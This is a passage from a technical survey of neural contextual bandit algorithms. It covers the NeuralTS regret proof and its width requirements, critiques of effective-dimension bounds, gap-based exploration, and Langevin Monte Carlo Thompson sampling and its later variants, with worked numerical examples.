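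Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for NeuralUCB, which reduces to the usual d√T when the model is linear. The visible difference is that the NeuralTS bound has an extra factor of 1 + c_T, about 7.4 with 10,000 rounds and ten arms. NeuralTS still samples from a widened distribution, since ν contains √d̃. But it draws only one number for each of K arms, so the largest random error grows at most logarithmically, and the bound avoids the extra √d of the infinite-arm case. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to adapt NeuralTS to reach √(d̃T), the neural equivalent of the best rate for finitely many arms.

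In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose ν by trying values between 0.00001 and 0.1. With R = 1, four arms and an effective dimension of 14, the theorem would require a value above 12. Their classification rewards had no added noise, so a smaller ν was reasonable, but the guarantee doesn't cover a value chosen this way.

### How the proof works

The proof first bounds two errors. With high probability, the network's prediction for every arm is within νσ + ε(m) of the true mean, where σ is the arm's uncertainty, computed from the matrix U, and ε(m) is an approximation error that shrinks as the network gets wider. In round t, every arm's random draw is within c_t·νσ of the network's prediction for that arm with probability at least 1 − 1/t².

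The proof next bounds the chance of an optimistic draw, in which the best arm's sampled reward exceeds its true reward. Ignoring ε(m), the true reward is at most one standard deviation νσ above the arm's prediction, so a normal draw exceeds it at least 16% of the time. The proof uses a looser bound of 1/(4e√π), or about 5%. NeuralUCB doesn't need this step because the best arm's score is at least its true reward whenever the confidence intervals hold.

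In the proof, an arm is saturated if its reward falls short of the best arm's by at least (1 + c_t)νσ + 2ε(m). That shortfall is so large compared with the arm's uncertainty that its draw can't beat an optimistic draw for the best arm. NeuralTS therefore chooses an unsaturated arm with probability at least about 5%, minus a term that shrinks as 1/t². When it does, the regret in that round is small or the arm is uncertain enough that trying it is informative.

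This gives an expected regret per round of at most a constant times (1 + c_t)νσ for the chosen arm, plus small errors. The constant is large because the optimistic draw may happen only once in 20 rounds. The uncertainties of the chosen arms add up to at most order √(d̃T), since each trial adds to U. In this proof, random sampling increases the regret bound by a constant and a logarithmic factor, while the effective dimension comes from the uncertainty estimate that both algorithms share.

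### The width the theorem needs

For ε(m) to be negligible, the width must grow at least like T⁶K⁶L⁶. With 10,000 rounds, ten arms and L = 2, that is about 6 × 10³¹ units per hidden layer, ignoring constants. Another part of the condition grows even faster, like T¹³. Zhang and colleagues used 100 units and attribute the mismatch to the limits of current theory.

Improving the constants would not be enough. In such a wide network, the weights hardly move during training, so the gradient features stay almost fixed. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a version with fixed gradient features did worse than the full algorithm. The theorem is therefore most accurate for networks that barely learn new features, even though learning them is part of what makes neural bandits useful.

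### When the bounds grow faster than regret can

Even with a wide enough network, d̃ may grow with T. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the regret bounds for both NeuralUCB and NeuralTS can be linear in T or worse. This doesn't show that either algorithm's measured regret grows linearly.

Part of their argument assumes that every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, which makes the numerator of d̃ at least TK·log(1 + λ₀/λ). If λ₀ stays constant as T grows, the NeuralTS bound grows at least as fast as T^1.5, although regret itself can grow no faster than T. They also construct rewards that depend on every eigenvector of H to a similar degree. Large eigenvalues increase d̃, and with these rewards small ones increase hᵀH⁻¹h, so the bound grows at least linearly in T either way.

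For some of these problems, a linear regret bound is correct because no algorithm can do better. Suppose each round offers two new arms whose gradient features are orthogonal to all earlier ones, and coin flips made in advance fix each arm's reward at 0 or 1. Nothing learned in one round helps in the next. The better arm's reward averages 0.75 and any algorithm's reward averages 0.5, so regret grows by an average of 0.25 per round.

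A related objection is that the regret bound can grow linearly or faster even for reward functions that an algorithm can learn. Information gain, Γ(T), is the largest value of log det(I + H/λ) over any T contexts, which is essentially the effective dimension for the least favourable contexts. For the usual activation function, max(0, z), and contexts with d features, the best known upper bound on Γ(T) is of order T^((d−1)/d). A regret bound of Γ√T is therefore linear in T with two features and grows as T^1.45 with 20. Because d̃ depends on the contexts that actually appear, the bound can still be useful if those contexts lie close to a few directions in gradient-feature space.

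Kassraie and Krause (2021), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, obtain a sublinear regret bound for general contexts by changing how the algorithm uses its data. Ordinary UCB chooses each arm based on earlier rewards, so the noise in those rewards affects which contexts enter the data, and the confidence intervals must be wider to allow for this. Their algorithm, SupNeuralUCB, groups its observations by level of uncertainty so that the contexts in a group don't depend on the noise in that group's rewards. Narrower intervals are then valid, and the bound falls from Γ√T to √(ΓT).

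The improved bound is barely sublinear. With 20 features it grows as T^0.975, so halving the bound on average regret per round would take about a trillion times as many rounds. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, get better rates with smoother activation functions. With max(0, z)², the exponent for 20 features falls to 0.93, and it approaches 0.5 as the smoothness increases.

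SupNeuralUCB also performs poorly in practice because it explores too much. Salgia and colleagues designed NeuralGCB to keep the √(ΓT) bound with less exploration. It maintains a network for each group and moves through the groups from high to low uncertainty, dropping arms whose upper bound is below another arm's lower bound. If the reward of the arm with the highest upper bound is well estimated, NeuralGCB plays that arm immediately. If some arm is still too uncertain for the current group, NeuralGCB plays the arm with the highest predicted reward for a limited number of rounds before testing uncertain ones.

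NeuralGCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and SupNeuralUCB over 2,000 rounds on synthetic problems and two classification datasets. But Salgia and colleagues set each algorithm's exploration level by its theoretical formula. That probably hurt NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, which normally run with much smaller, tuned values.

The more recent *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2026) improves other parts of the bound for UCB algorithms with rewards of 0 or 1, such as clicks. Its bounds involve κ, where 1/κ is the smallest variance a reward can have. If every arm has a click rate near 1%, the variance is about 0.01 and κ is about 100. A 2025 bound by Verma and colleagues is of order κd̃√T. Bae and Lee reduce this to d̃√(κT) with one algorithm and d̃√(T/κ*) with another, where κ* depends on the variance of the best arms. In the example, the factor multiplying d̃√T falls from 100 to 10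 and then to 0.1. The gain comes from weighting each observation by its estimated variance, which is lower for rare clicks than for a coin flip. All three bounds still contain d̃, so the objection about its growth remains.

### Exploring from predicted gaps

An algorithm can also explore at random without estimating any uncertainty. Deb and colleagues propose NeuSquareCB, which turns the differences between predicted rewards into probabilities. If b is the arm with the highest prediction, every other arm a has probability

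p_a = 1 / (K + γ(f_b − f_a)),

and arm b gets the rest. A larger γ means less exploration. With two arms, predictions of 0.60 and 0.55 and γ = 100, the second arm has a probability of 1/7, or 14%. If its prediction were 0.30, the probability would be 3%.

The algorithm needs only one prediction per arm, with no gradient features for the arms it doesn't choose and no matrix to invert. But for fixed predictions and γ, it chooses an arm with the same probability whether it has tried that arm three times or 3,000 times. Its regret bound of √(KT) reflects this by growing with the square root of the number of arms, K, while the NeuralTS bound depends on K directly only through logarithms.

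The √(KT) bound does not include an effective dimension. Deb and colleagues derive it from an earlier result that limits bandit regret to order √(KT·S), where S is the network's cumulative excess prediction loss compared with the best fixed weights. They argue that S grows only as log T if small random perturbations of the network's output give the training loss a unique minimum. This claim seems too strong as stated, because the coin-flip problem appears to meet the theorem's assumptions, yet no algorithm can have sublinear regret on it. The difficulty of the reward function must therefore enter through the theorem's conditions or hidden constants.

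A second version, NeuFastCB, uses a loss suited to outcomes between 0 and 1 and has a bound of order √(L*K) + K, where L* is the total loss of always choosing the best arm. In classification problems the correct class has no loss, so L* is zero and the bound falls to order K. Deb and colleagues tested both versions on six classification datasets, shifting the data every 500 rounds towards the class that the algorithm was getting wrong most often. NeuFastCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and ε-greedy on all six, and the lowest overall. They ran it without the perturbations used in the theorem, and they ran NeuralUCB and NeuralTS with only the diagonal of the uncertainty matrix, an approximation that Jia and colleagues had found to increase regret on some problems.

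## LMC-TS: drawing whole networks with noisy gradient descent

NeuralTS and NeuralUCB train a network and then separately estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Langevin Monte Carlo Thompson sampling (LMC-TS), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead adds random noise to the training itself, so the final weights are approximately a random draw from the posterior. The algorithm then plays the arm that this network ranks highest. It needs no covariance matrix or gradient features, but each new draw takes many training steps.

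### One round of the algorithm

For a neural reward model, Xu and colleagues use the loss

L(θ) = Σₛ (f(xₛ; θ) − rₛ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

summed over all the arms chosen so far. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm starts from the weights it ended with in the previous round. This is a warm start, whereas NeuralTS goes back to its original random weights each time it trains.
2. It takes K noisy gradient steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2η/β)·ε. Here η is the step size, β is the inverse temperature, and ε is a new vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight.
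3. It computes the resulting network's prediction for every arm and plays the arm with the highest one.
4. It adds the observed reward to the data, which slightly changes the loss for the next round.

Without the noise, LMC-TS would be ordinary gradient descent followed by a greedy choice. The noise keeps the weights moving around the best fit, and a larger β keeps them closer to it. Halving the step size halves the movement due to the gradient but divides the noise by only √2, so the weights end up about as spread out as they would with larger steps.

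Because a single network scores all the arms, its errors on similar arms rise and fall together. LMC-TS therefore avoids the problem that NeuralTS has with near-copies of an arm, without computing any covariances. It also uses the network's predictions directly rather than a linear approximation of them.

### Which distribution the steps sample from

When the steps are very small, they approximate Langevin dynamics, the motion of a particle that drifts downhill on the loss while random collisions push it around. In a large cloud of such particles with density ρ, drift moves particles downhill at a rate of ρ∇L, and diffusion moves them from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate of ∇ρ/β. If ρ is proportional to exp(−βL), then ∇ρ = −βρ∇L, so the two flows cancel and ρ is the stationary distribution.

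For a linear model, L equals (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) plus a constant, so the stationary density is proportional to

exp(−β(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)).

A Gaussian with covariance Σ has a density proportional to exp(−½(θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − θ̂)). Matching the two exponents gives Σ⁻¹ = 2βV, so the draws come from N(θ̂, (2βV)⁻¹).

Xu and colleagues instead give the covariance as (βV)⁻¹, which is twice as large, and repeat it in their conference slides. They seem to have overlooked the ½ in the Gaussian density. The more detailed formula in their appendix approaches (2βV)⁻¹ as the step size shrinks, if a misprinted V is corrected to V⁻¹. *Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, and prints the detailed formula correctly.

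The missing factor didn't affect the experiments, because Xu and colleagues tuned β, but it would matter to someone who sets β from a known noise level. If the rewards have Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the prior matches the penalty, the exact posterior has covariance σ²V⁻¹, so β should be 1/(2σ²). The published formula gives 1/σ², and draws made with that value would have half the correct variance.

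### A one-dimensional example

Suppose there is one parameter, the loss is 10(θ − μ)², β = 5 and η = 0.01. Here V = 10, so the target variance is 1/(2 × 5 × 10) = 0.010. The gradient is 20(θ − μ), and each step changes the deviation e = θ − μ to

0.8e + 0.063ε.

Each step removes a fifth of the old deviation and adds noise with variance 2 × 0.01/5 = 0.004. The variance v settles where v = 0.64v + 0.004, which gives v = 0.0111, 11% above the target. This discretisation bias arises because the algorithm takes finite steps instead of moving continuously. In general, the variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηV), which agrees with the exact limit that *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (Wibisono, 2018) derives for Gaussian targets.

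Each step multiplies the starting error by 0.8, so it falls to 1% after 21 steps. If the loss is the much flatter 0.1(θ − μ)², the factor is 0.998 and the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps. The table shows how both numbers depend on the step size.

| Step size η | Variance when V = 10 (target 0.010) | Steps to 1% when V = 10 | Steps to 1% when V = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | 228 | about 23,000 |
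| 0.01 | 0.0111 | 21 | about 2,300 |
| 0.025 | 0.0133 | 7 | 919 |
| 0.09 | 0.1000 | 21 | 254 |

At η = 0.1 the chain with V = 10 becomes unstable, and its variance grows without limit.

Running the chain for longer doesn't remove the bias, because a chain with a fixed step size converges to the wrong distribution (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019, *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*). Xu and colleagues say that their draws become arbitrarily accurate if K is large enough, but this is true only if the step size also shrinks. With a fixed step size, LMC-TS has a fixed error, as the Laplace approximation does, although the user can reduce the error in LMC-TS by taking more and smaller steps. For linear models, LMC-TS is less accurate than the Laplace approximation.

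One way to correct the bias is to accept or reject each step with a probability that depends on how much the loss changed, but this requires computing the loss as well as its gradient. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (Chok, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation, which replaces the noise in each step with the average of the current and previous noise vectors. In the example above, this gives a variance of exactly 0.010. Chok considers uncorrected samplers reasonable when the computation needed for a correction outweighs the harm from the bias, as in very large models. That is probably the case here, since a standard deviation of 0.105 instead of 0.100 means slightly more exploration, and a bad choice of β could easily have a larger effect.

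### The condition number

A real model has many parameters, and one step size has to work for all of them. Suppose V is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. The steep direction limits the step size to less than 0.1, and the flat direction then determines how many steps the chain needs. The condition number κ, the ratio of V's largest eigenvalue λ_max to its smallest, is 100 here. With a step size of 1/(4λ_max), the error in the flattest direction is multiplied by 1 − 1/(2κ) at each step, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to κ.

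The algorithm has explored the flat directions least. The posterior is widest there and random exploration is most useful, but the chain moves most slowly. If the chain starts at the best fit with η = 0.01, then after 100 steps its standard deviation in the flat direction is only 57% of what it should be.

Warm starts help because they keep the noise from earlier rounds in the weights. If the loss barely changes for ten rounds of 100 steps each, the variance in the flat direction reaches 98% of its target. But consecutive draws are far from independent, because each round keeps 82% of the previous round's deviation in that direction. A network that predicts unusually high rewards therefore tends to keep doing so for several rounds.

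A successful bandit algorithm can also increase the condition number κ by repeatedly playing a good arm. In the two-arm linear example from the first section, V had diagonal entries 4 and 2, so κ was 2. If the algorithm plays the first arm another 1,000 times, the entries become 1,004 and 2, and κ rises to 502. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that κ can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, although it stays bounded if the arms are diverse enough.

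They also point out that Newton's method would remove the dependence on κ, but it rescales each step using V⁻¹, which brings back the matrix that LMC-TS was designed to avoid. The preconditioned sampler that Anand and Liaw describe also needs this matrix, because it multiplies the gradient by V⁻¹ and the noise by V^(−1/2). Chok warns that using a full covariance matrix like this may be infeasible with more than about 1,000 parameters.

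### The regret theorem for linear models

Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards whose noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with scale R, the regret of LMC-TS is with probability 1 − δ at most

C·R·d·log(1/δ)·√(dT·log³(1 + T/(λd))),

where C is a constant. This is of order d√(dT), the same as the guarantee for LinTS. With finitely many arms, they say that the extra √d can be replaced by a logarithmic factor in the number of arms. *Tight Regret and Complexity Bounds for Thompson Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo* later reached the optimal order by combining Langevin sampling with a rule that explores more.

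The proof follows the one for NeuralTS, with a probability of at least 1/(2√(2eπ)), or about 12%, that the best arm's draw is optimistic. Warm starts complicate the proof because they carry noise from one round into the next. The draw in round t is still Gaussian, but its mean is a weighted average of the best fits in all rounds so far, and its covariance includes noise from all of them. The proof therefore requires enough gradient steps per round to make the contributions from earlier rounds negligible.

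The theorem gives this number as

K = κ·log(3R√(2dT·log(T³/δ))).

With 20 features, 10,000 rounds, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9κ. The proof derives 2κ times a logarithm, which is about 19κ, and Ishfaq and colleagues include the 2 in their version. With the 2 included, the algorithm would need about 185,000 steps in a single round if κ grew to 10,000.

The theorem also appears to set the inverse temperature β incorrectly. It uses 1/β = 4R√(d·log(T³/δ)), which is about 99 in this example. The sampled reward of an arm then has a standard deviation of about 7s(x), where s(x) is the uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x). But the confidence interval in the proof extends about 26s(x) on each side of the estimate, so the spread of the sampled rewards could be far too narrow for them to be optimistic 12% of the time. The proof derives a lower bound on the variance, then uses it for the standard deviation without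 taking the square root. Setting 1/√β, instead of 1/β, to 4R√(d·log(T³/δ)) repairs this step. The order of the regret bound stays the same because the later part of the proof already allows for the wider draws. Ishfaq and colleagues do give a condition on 1/√β.

There would be little reason to use LMC-TS on a small linear problem, even if the theorem were corrected. Once V is stored, each noisy step takes roughly d² operations. With 20 features and 100 steps, that is about 40,000 operations per round, while factorising V from scratch to draw an exact sample takes on the order of 20³ = 8,000. LMC-TS becomes advantageous when the model has so many parameters that V doesn't fit in memory.

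### Why the theorem does not cover networks

That is the situation with neural networks, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because its proof relies on a quadratic loss, which makes every draw exactly Gaussian.

Logistic models, which predict the probability of a click as 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)), are an intermediate case. Their posterior is not Gaussian, but their loss is convex, so it has a single valley, and standard results show that the Langevin steps converge to the posterior apart from the discretisation bias. Only the regret analysis is missing, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

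A network's loss is not convex and can have several valleys separated by ridges. At a point on a ridge that is h above the valley floor, the stationary density is exp(−βh) times the density at the floor. With β = 5 and h = 2, this factor is about 1/22,000, so the chain would rarely cross the ridge. The loss is a sum over all past rounds, so ridges tend to get higher as data accumulate. Ten times as much data could raise h to 20, which would reduce the factor to exp(−100).

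Xu and colleagues cite Vempala and Wibisono for convergence on non-convex losses. That result assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much ridges and flat regions slow the chain down. *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound under this condition. After k steps of size γ, the distance to the target distribution has one part that shrinks like exp(−kγ/(βC)) and another that is proportional to γC and to the number of parameters. The constant C comes from the inequality and can depend on both β and the number of parameters. A large C slows convergence and requires smaller steps. Xu and colleagues don't estimate C for their networks, so they have no guarantee that 100 steps are enough.

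Getting stuck in one valley is harmless when the others give identical predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its predictions. But Thompson sampling may explore too little if the valleys it misses predict different rewards for untried arms, because those disagreements should make it explore. Ishfaq and colleagues add that deep networks often have very uneven curvature and saddle points, which make plain Langevin sampling inefficient. For their deep networks, they switched to a version based on Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

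### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues first ran simulations with 20 features, 50 arms and 10,000 rounds. They tested linear, logistic and quadratic rewards, and ran the linear case both with a fixed set of arms and with a new set every round. LMC-TS had the lowest regret on all four problems.

LMC-TS beat LinTS on the linear problems even though LinTS draws exactly from the distribution that LMC-TS approximates, so better posterior samples can't explain the advantage. Xu and colleagues tuned one constant for LinTS but both the step size and the temperature for LMC-TS, which may have helped LMC-TS. The chain may also have explored less than a true posterior sample would. It ran for 100 steps per round, with a step size that shrinks as 1/t. If the eigenvalues of V ranged from 1 to 10,000 at round 10,000 and the step size were 1/40,000, those 100 steps would leave 99.5% of the previous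 deviation in the flattest direction. LMC-TS still did well, which suggests that low regret on these problems didn't require an independent posterior sample every round.

On the quadratic problem, all the neural algorithms used a four-layer network with 20 units per layer and took 100 gradient steps per round. LMC-TS had much lower regret than NeuralTS and NeuralUCB, while LinTS and LinUCB did poorly.

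The tests on real data used four classification datasets from the UCI repository (Shuttle, Magic, Mushroom and Covertype) and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. As in the NeuralUCB experiments, each category was an arm. Xu and colleagues chose the better of two network shapes for each algorithm and tuned the other settings by grid search. LMC-TS had lower regret than the other neural algorithms on all four UCI datasets. On CIFAR-10 it clearly beat every competitor except Neural-LinUCB, which explores using only the last layer. Neural-LinUCB learned almost as fast but ended with higher regret. No algorithm got its average regret on CIFAR-10 much below 0.6 over about 100,000 rounds, compared with 0.9 for random guessing.

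In these experiments, NeuralTS and NeuralUCB used only the diagonal of their uncertainty matrix, which can increase their regret. The full matrix was impractical on CIFAR-10, where a network with 30,720 inputs and 100 units in its first layer has over three million weights, so the matrix would have more than nine trillion entries. The experiments are therefore good evidence that LMC-TS could beat the versions of NeuralTS and NeuralUCB that people can run on large networks, but they don't show that it explores better than the full-matrix versions. In 2025, Anand and Liaw got less favourable results for Langevin methods with neural networks.

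### Where the time went

Xu and colleagues also timed 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. They reported the total time and the time spent selecting arms. The difference is presumably mostly training time.

| Seconds for 1,000 rounds | NeuralTS | LMC-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Arm selection | 174.1 | 9.0 |
| Everything else | 601.9 | 653.7 |
| Total | 776.0 | 662.7 |

LMC-TS selected arms 19 times as fast as NeuralTS, but its total time was only 15% lower. Arm selection took 22% of NeuralTS's time, so eliminating it would have reduced the total by at most 22%. The rest of LMC-TS's work took 52 seconds longer, which offset part of the time saved.

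LMC-TS probably selects arms faster because it only needs the network's ten predictions, while the diagonal version of NeuralTS needs a gradient and a standard deviation for each of the ten arms. Xu and colleagues attribute the faster selection to not having to invert a large matrix or sample from a Gaussian with unequal variances, but the diagonal version of NeuralTS does neither.

They don't explain the extra 52 seconds, but generating the noise may account for some of that time. With three million weights and 100 steps, LMC-TS would draw 300 million random numbers per round, while NeuralTS draws ten. Random draws add almost nothing to the running time of NeuralTS, but they may add a measurable amount to that of LMC-TS.

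The comparison depends heavily on how much each algorithm trains. Assuming the 653.7 seconds are proportional to the number of steps, LMC-TS would lose its advantage in total time if it needed 17% more steps. NeuralTS can also train less often, as Zhou and colleagues did with NeuralUCB, and still make a fresh draw every round. Training only every tenth round would cut its total to about 234 seconds, though its regret might rise. LMC-TS can't save time this way without reusing its draws, because its training steps produce them. A problem with hundreds of arms, however, would favour LMC-TS.

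## How accurate the samples must be, and how later Langevin methods cut the steps

LMC-TS takes a limited number of gradient steps, so its draws never follow the posterior exactly. A small error that doesn't shrink over time can make regret grow linearly, although many other errors of the same size do little harm. Later Langevin methods have good regret guarantees with few steps per round, but only for bandits without contexts, where each arm has its own parameters and a fixed reward distribution.

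### How a small error can cause linear regret

In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) study what happens when the algorithm samples from a distribution Q that always stays close to the posterior Π. They measure closeness with a family of divergences that includes both directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(Π, Q) is the average of log(Π/Q) over draws from the posterior and is large if Q misses plausible reward models. KL(Q, Π) is the average of log(Q/Π) over draws from Q and is large if Q often produces implausible ones.

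Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 0.1, and the approximation Q must keep its divergence from the posterior, KL(Π, Q), to at most 0.01. Phan and colleagues construct Q by dividing the probability of every model in which arm 1 is better by e^0.01 and moving the probability this removes to models in which arm 2 is better. This Q meets the limit, but Thompson sampling with Q picks arm 2 at least about 1% of the time, even when the posterior is almost certain that arm 1 is better. Regret therefore grows by about 1,000 per million rounds. More data doesn't help, because the same construction works for every posterior.

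A limit on KL(Q, Π) allows the opposite error, too little exploration. Suppose arm 1 is a modified version of arm 2, and the modification's effect is independent of how good arm 2 is. The prior gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being better, but arm 1 is actually better. Suppose Q drops every model in which arm 1 is better and rescales the rest. Then KL(Q, Π) = log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and the algorithm always plays arm 2. It learns arm 2's reward precisely but nothing about the modification, so the posterior probability stays at 90% and the divergence at 0.105. The algorithm loses the full gap between the arms' mean rewards in every round. Exact Thompson sampling would try arm 1 in about 10% of the early rounds and learn that it is better.

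Forced exploration corrects this second error. If the algorithm plays a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds, but the number keeps growing, so the posterior eventually concentrates on the best arm. The limit on KL(Q, Π) then makes Q concentrate on that arm too. Phan and colleagues prove that average regret per round goes to zero, even if the permitted divergence is large. They don't prove how quickly this happens, and it could be slow. For example, with a limit of 0.105, Q can still play arm 2 about 1.2% of the time when the posterior probability that arm 2 is better has fallen to one in a million.

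In simulations with two arms, Phan and colleagues multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 or 0.3. Both versions had more regret than exact sampling over 100 rounds, and forced exploration helped only the 0.3 version. It also helped in a 50-arm problem where the approximation kept only the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix. The diagonal versions of NeuralTS and NeuralUCB make the same approximation, but for network weights instead of arm means, so a little random exploration might help them too.

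These theorems show that a small constant divergence doesn't guarantee low regret, but not that every such divergence causes linear regret. A distribution that is too wide by a constant factor still narrows as data arrive, and the regret proofs for LinTS and NeuralTS widen the distribution on purpose. The 11% excess variance in the one-dimensional LMC-TS example is therefore probably harmless, provided the step size shrinks as the loss gets steeper. A chain stuck in one valley of a neural network's loss is more worrying, because it can leave out every model in which another arm is better. Forced exploration might not fix this, because if the new data favour a different valley and the chain can't reach it, KL(Q, Π) grows without limit and the theorem no longer applies.

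### Logarithmic regret with a fixed number of steps

Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, study sampling errors that shrink as an arm is tried more often. In their example, arm 1 has a mean reward of 1 and arm 2 a mean reward of 0. After n trials of arm 2, the sampler returns the false value 2 for that arm's mean with probability n^(−c), and otherwise draws from the correct posterior. The regret over T rounds is then at least of order T^(1−c). They conclude that logarithmic regret requires an error of order 1/n or smaller.

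In this example, even an error of 1/n is too large. The algorithm would play arm 2 with probability about 1/n in each round, so n would grow as √(2T), reaching about 141 after 10,000 rounds. For n to grow only logarithmically, the probability of a false draw must fall exponentially in n.

A useful guarantee must therefore limit how often the sampler produces extreme values. Mazumdar and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn the sampler's distribution into the posterior. Their bound holds for every order p, and higher orders give more weight to rare, long moves. The allowed distance shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as the posterior's width, but controlling the high orders keeps extreme draws rare enough.

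Their algorithm stores a separate parameter vector for each arm and samples it as follows:

1. It starts from the arm's previous Langevin sample.
2. It takes a number of Langevin steps of order κ², each using a random subset of the arm's past rewards. The size of the subset is also of order κ². Here κ is the condition number of the arm's reward distribution, which stays fixed throughout the run.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with a variance proportional to 1/n, which widens the distribution enough for optimistic draws.

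The number of steps per round doesn't grow with the number of rounds if sampling starts from the previous sample. If each reward contributes a curvature between m and L, the total curvature after n rewards is at least nm. The step size is of order 1/(nκL), where κ = L/m, so each step removes a fraction of the old error of about nm/(nκL) = 1/κ². The n cancels because more data require smaller steps but also make the loss steeper. Starting from scratch would require a number of steps that grows as log n.

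This argument depends on strong assumptions. The log-likelihood of each reward must curve downwards in every direction of the parameter space. The reward distribution must also have a smooth, strongly log-concave density, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. This excludes rewards of 0 or 1, such as clicks. The prior must be log-concave, and the mean reward must be linear in the parameters.

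The curvature assumption is especially restrictive. If a reward is Gaussian with mean xᵀθ, its log-likelihood is flat in every direction of θ orthogonal to x, so the assumption fails whenever θ has more than one parameter. The same happens in a linear contextual bandit, so the condition number can grow. Mazumdar and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that every reward is informative about every parameter.

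Under these assumptions, they prove that regret grows as log T, the best possible rate for a fixed set of arms. In their simulations, the approximate samplers did about as well as exact Thompson sampling.

### Adding a velocity

Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo*, reduce the number of steps by giving the parameters a velocity. In ordinary Langevin sampling, the gradient and the noise move the parameters directly. In the underdamped version, they change the velocity v, and the velocity moves the parameters θ. In continuous time, leaving out the prior,

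dv = −γv dt − u∇L(θ) dt + noise and dθ = v dt.

Here L is the average loss per reward, u sets how strongly the gradient of L changes the velocity, and γ is friction, which slows the movement. Zheng and colleagues use γ = 2, so with a step size of 0.1, each step keeps e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of the old velocity.

The velocity in underdamped Langevin sampling smooths the path of the parameters. Over a short step of size h, the noise adds a variance of order h³ to the parameters, compared with order h in ordinary Langevin sampling. The underdamped sampler can therefore follow the continuous motion as accurately with larger steps, so it needs fewer of them. It has to store a velocity as large as the parameters, but it still needs only one gradient per step.

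For strongly log-concave distributions with d parameters, later Langevin methods are known to cut the number of steps needed for a fixed error ε from order d/ε² to order √d/ε. Ignoring constants, this is a reduction from 10,000 steps to 100 when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Zheng and colleagues describe their improvement for Thompson sampling as a reduction from d steps to √d. In the theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues, the number of steps has no explicit factor of d, but the permitted error grows as √d.

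Zheng and colleagues prove logarithmic regret under much the same assumptions as before. The bound contains a term of order d²κ² log T, while their bound for exact sampling grows only as d log T. They don't prove that the velocity reduces regret when both samplers take the same number of steps.

They tested this in simulations with ten arms and ten parameters per arm, averaging over 500 runs. With about √d steps, underdamped Langevin sampling had logarithmic regret and ordinary Langevin sampling had linear regret. Both used the same step size, which probably hurt the ordinary version because it needs smaller steps. With about d steps, both had logarithmic regret, but the underdamped version still had less. Its advantage was larger with 100 and 1,000 parameters. With a flat prior, regret kept rising roughly linearly for both, though more slowly for the underdamped version.

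A neural network has far more parameters than these problems do, so replacing d by √d could in principle save much computation. But the proof requires a log-concave posterior, and Zheng and colleagues leave other posteriors to future work. Underdamped samplers later performed poorly in Anand and Liaw's tests.

### One chain for the whole run

In these methods, every new reward changes the posterior, so the step size has to follow a schedule. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats all the updates for an arm as one chain with a fixed target, the posterior that T rewards from that arm would produce. Its algorithm, TS-SA, uses stochastic approximation, an old technique for averaging noisy estimates over time.

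TS-SA keeps one estimate θ for each arm. In each round:

1. It draws a parameter vector for every arm from N(θ, I/(τn)), where n is the number of times it has played the arm and τ is a setting. It plays the arm with the highest sampled reward.
2. For that arm, it takes a Langevin step using the newest reward X, giving ω = θ + h∇log p(X | θ) + √(2h)·ε.
3. It replaces θ with (1 − wₙ)θ + wₙω, where the weight wₙ shrinks as n grows.

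Suppose an arm's rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, so the gradient is X − θ. With h = 1 and wₙ = 1/n, the step gives ω = X + √2·ε, so θ is the average of all rewards so far, each with extra noise of variance 2. Its error has variance 3/n, compared with 1/n for the plain average. The step size h stays constant because the shrinking weight wₙ replaces a decreasing step-size schedule.

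The count n sets the deliberate spread in step 1, as in ordinary Thompson sampling with Gaussian rewards. The Langevin chain mainly supplies the estimate θ, and Wang et al. say they aim for an accurate estimate rather than a faithful posterior. The final noise that Mazumdar et al. and Zheng et al. add also depends on n.

A contextual bandit has no count as simple as n, because an arm with a new feature vector may be similar to some earlier arms and different from others. The natural replacement for 1/√n is √(xᵀV⁻¹x), so extending TS-SA to contexts would require the matrix V again, unless the chain could produce samples with the right spread.

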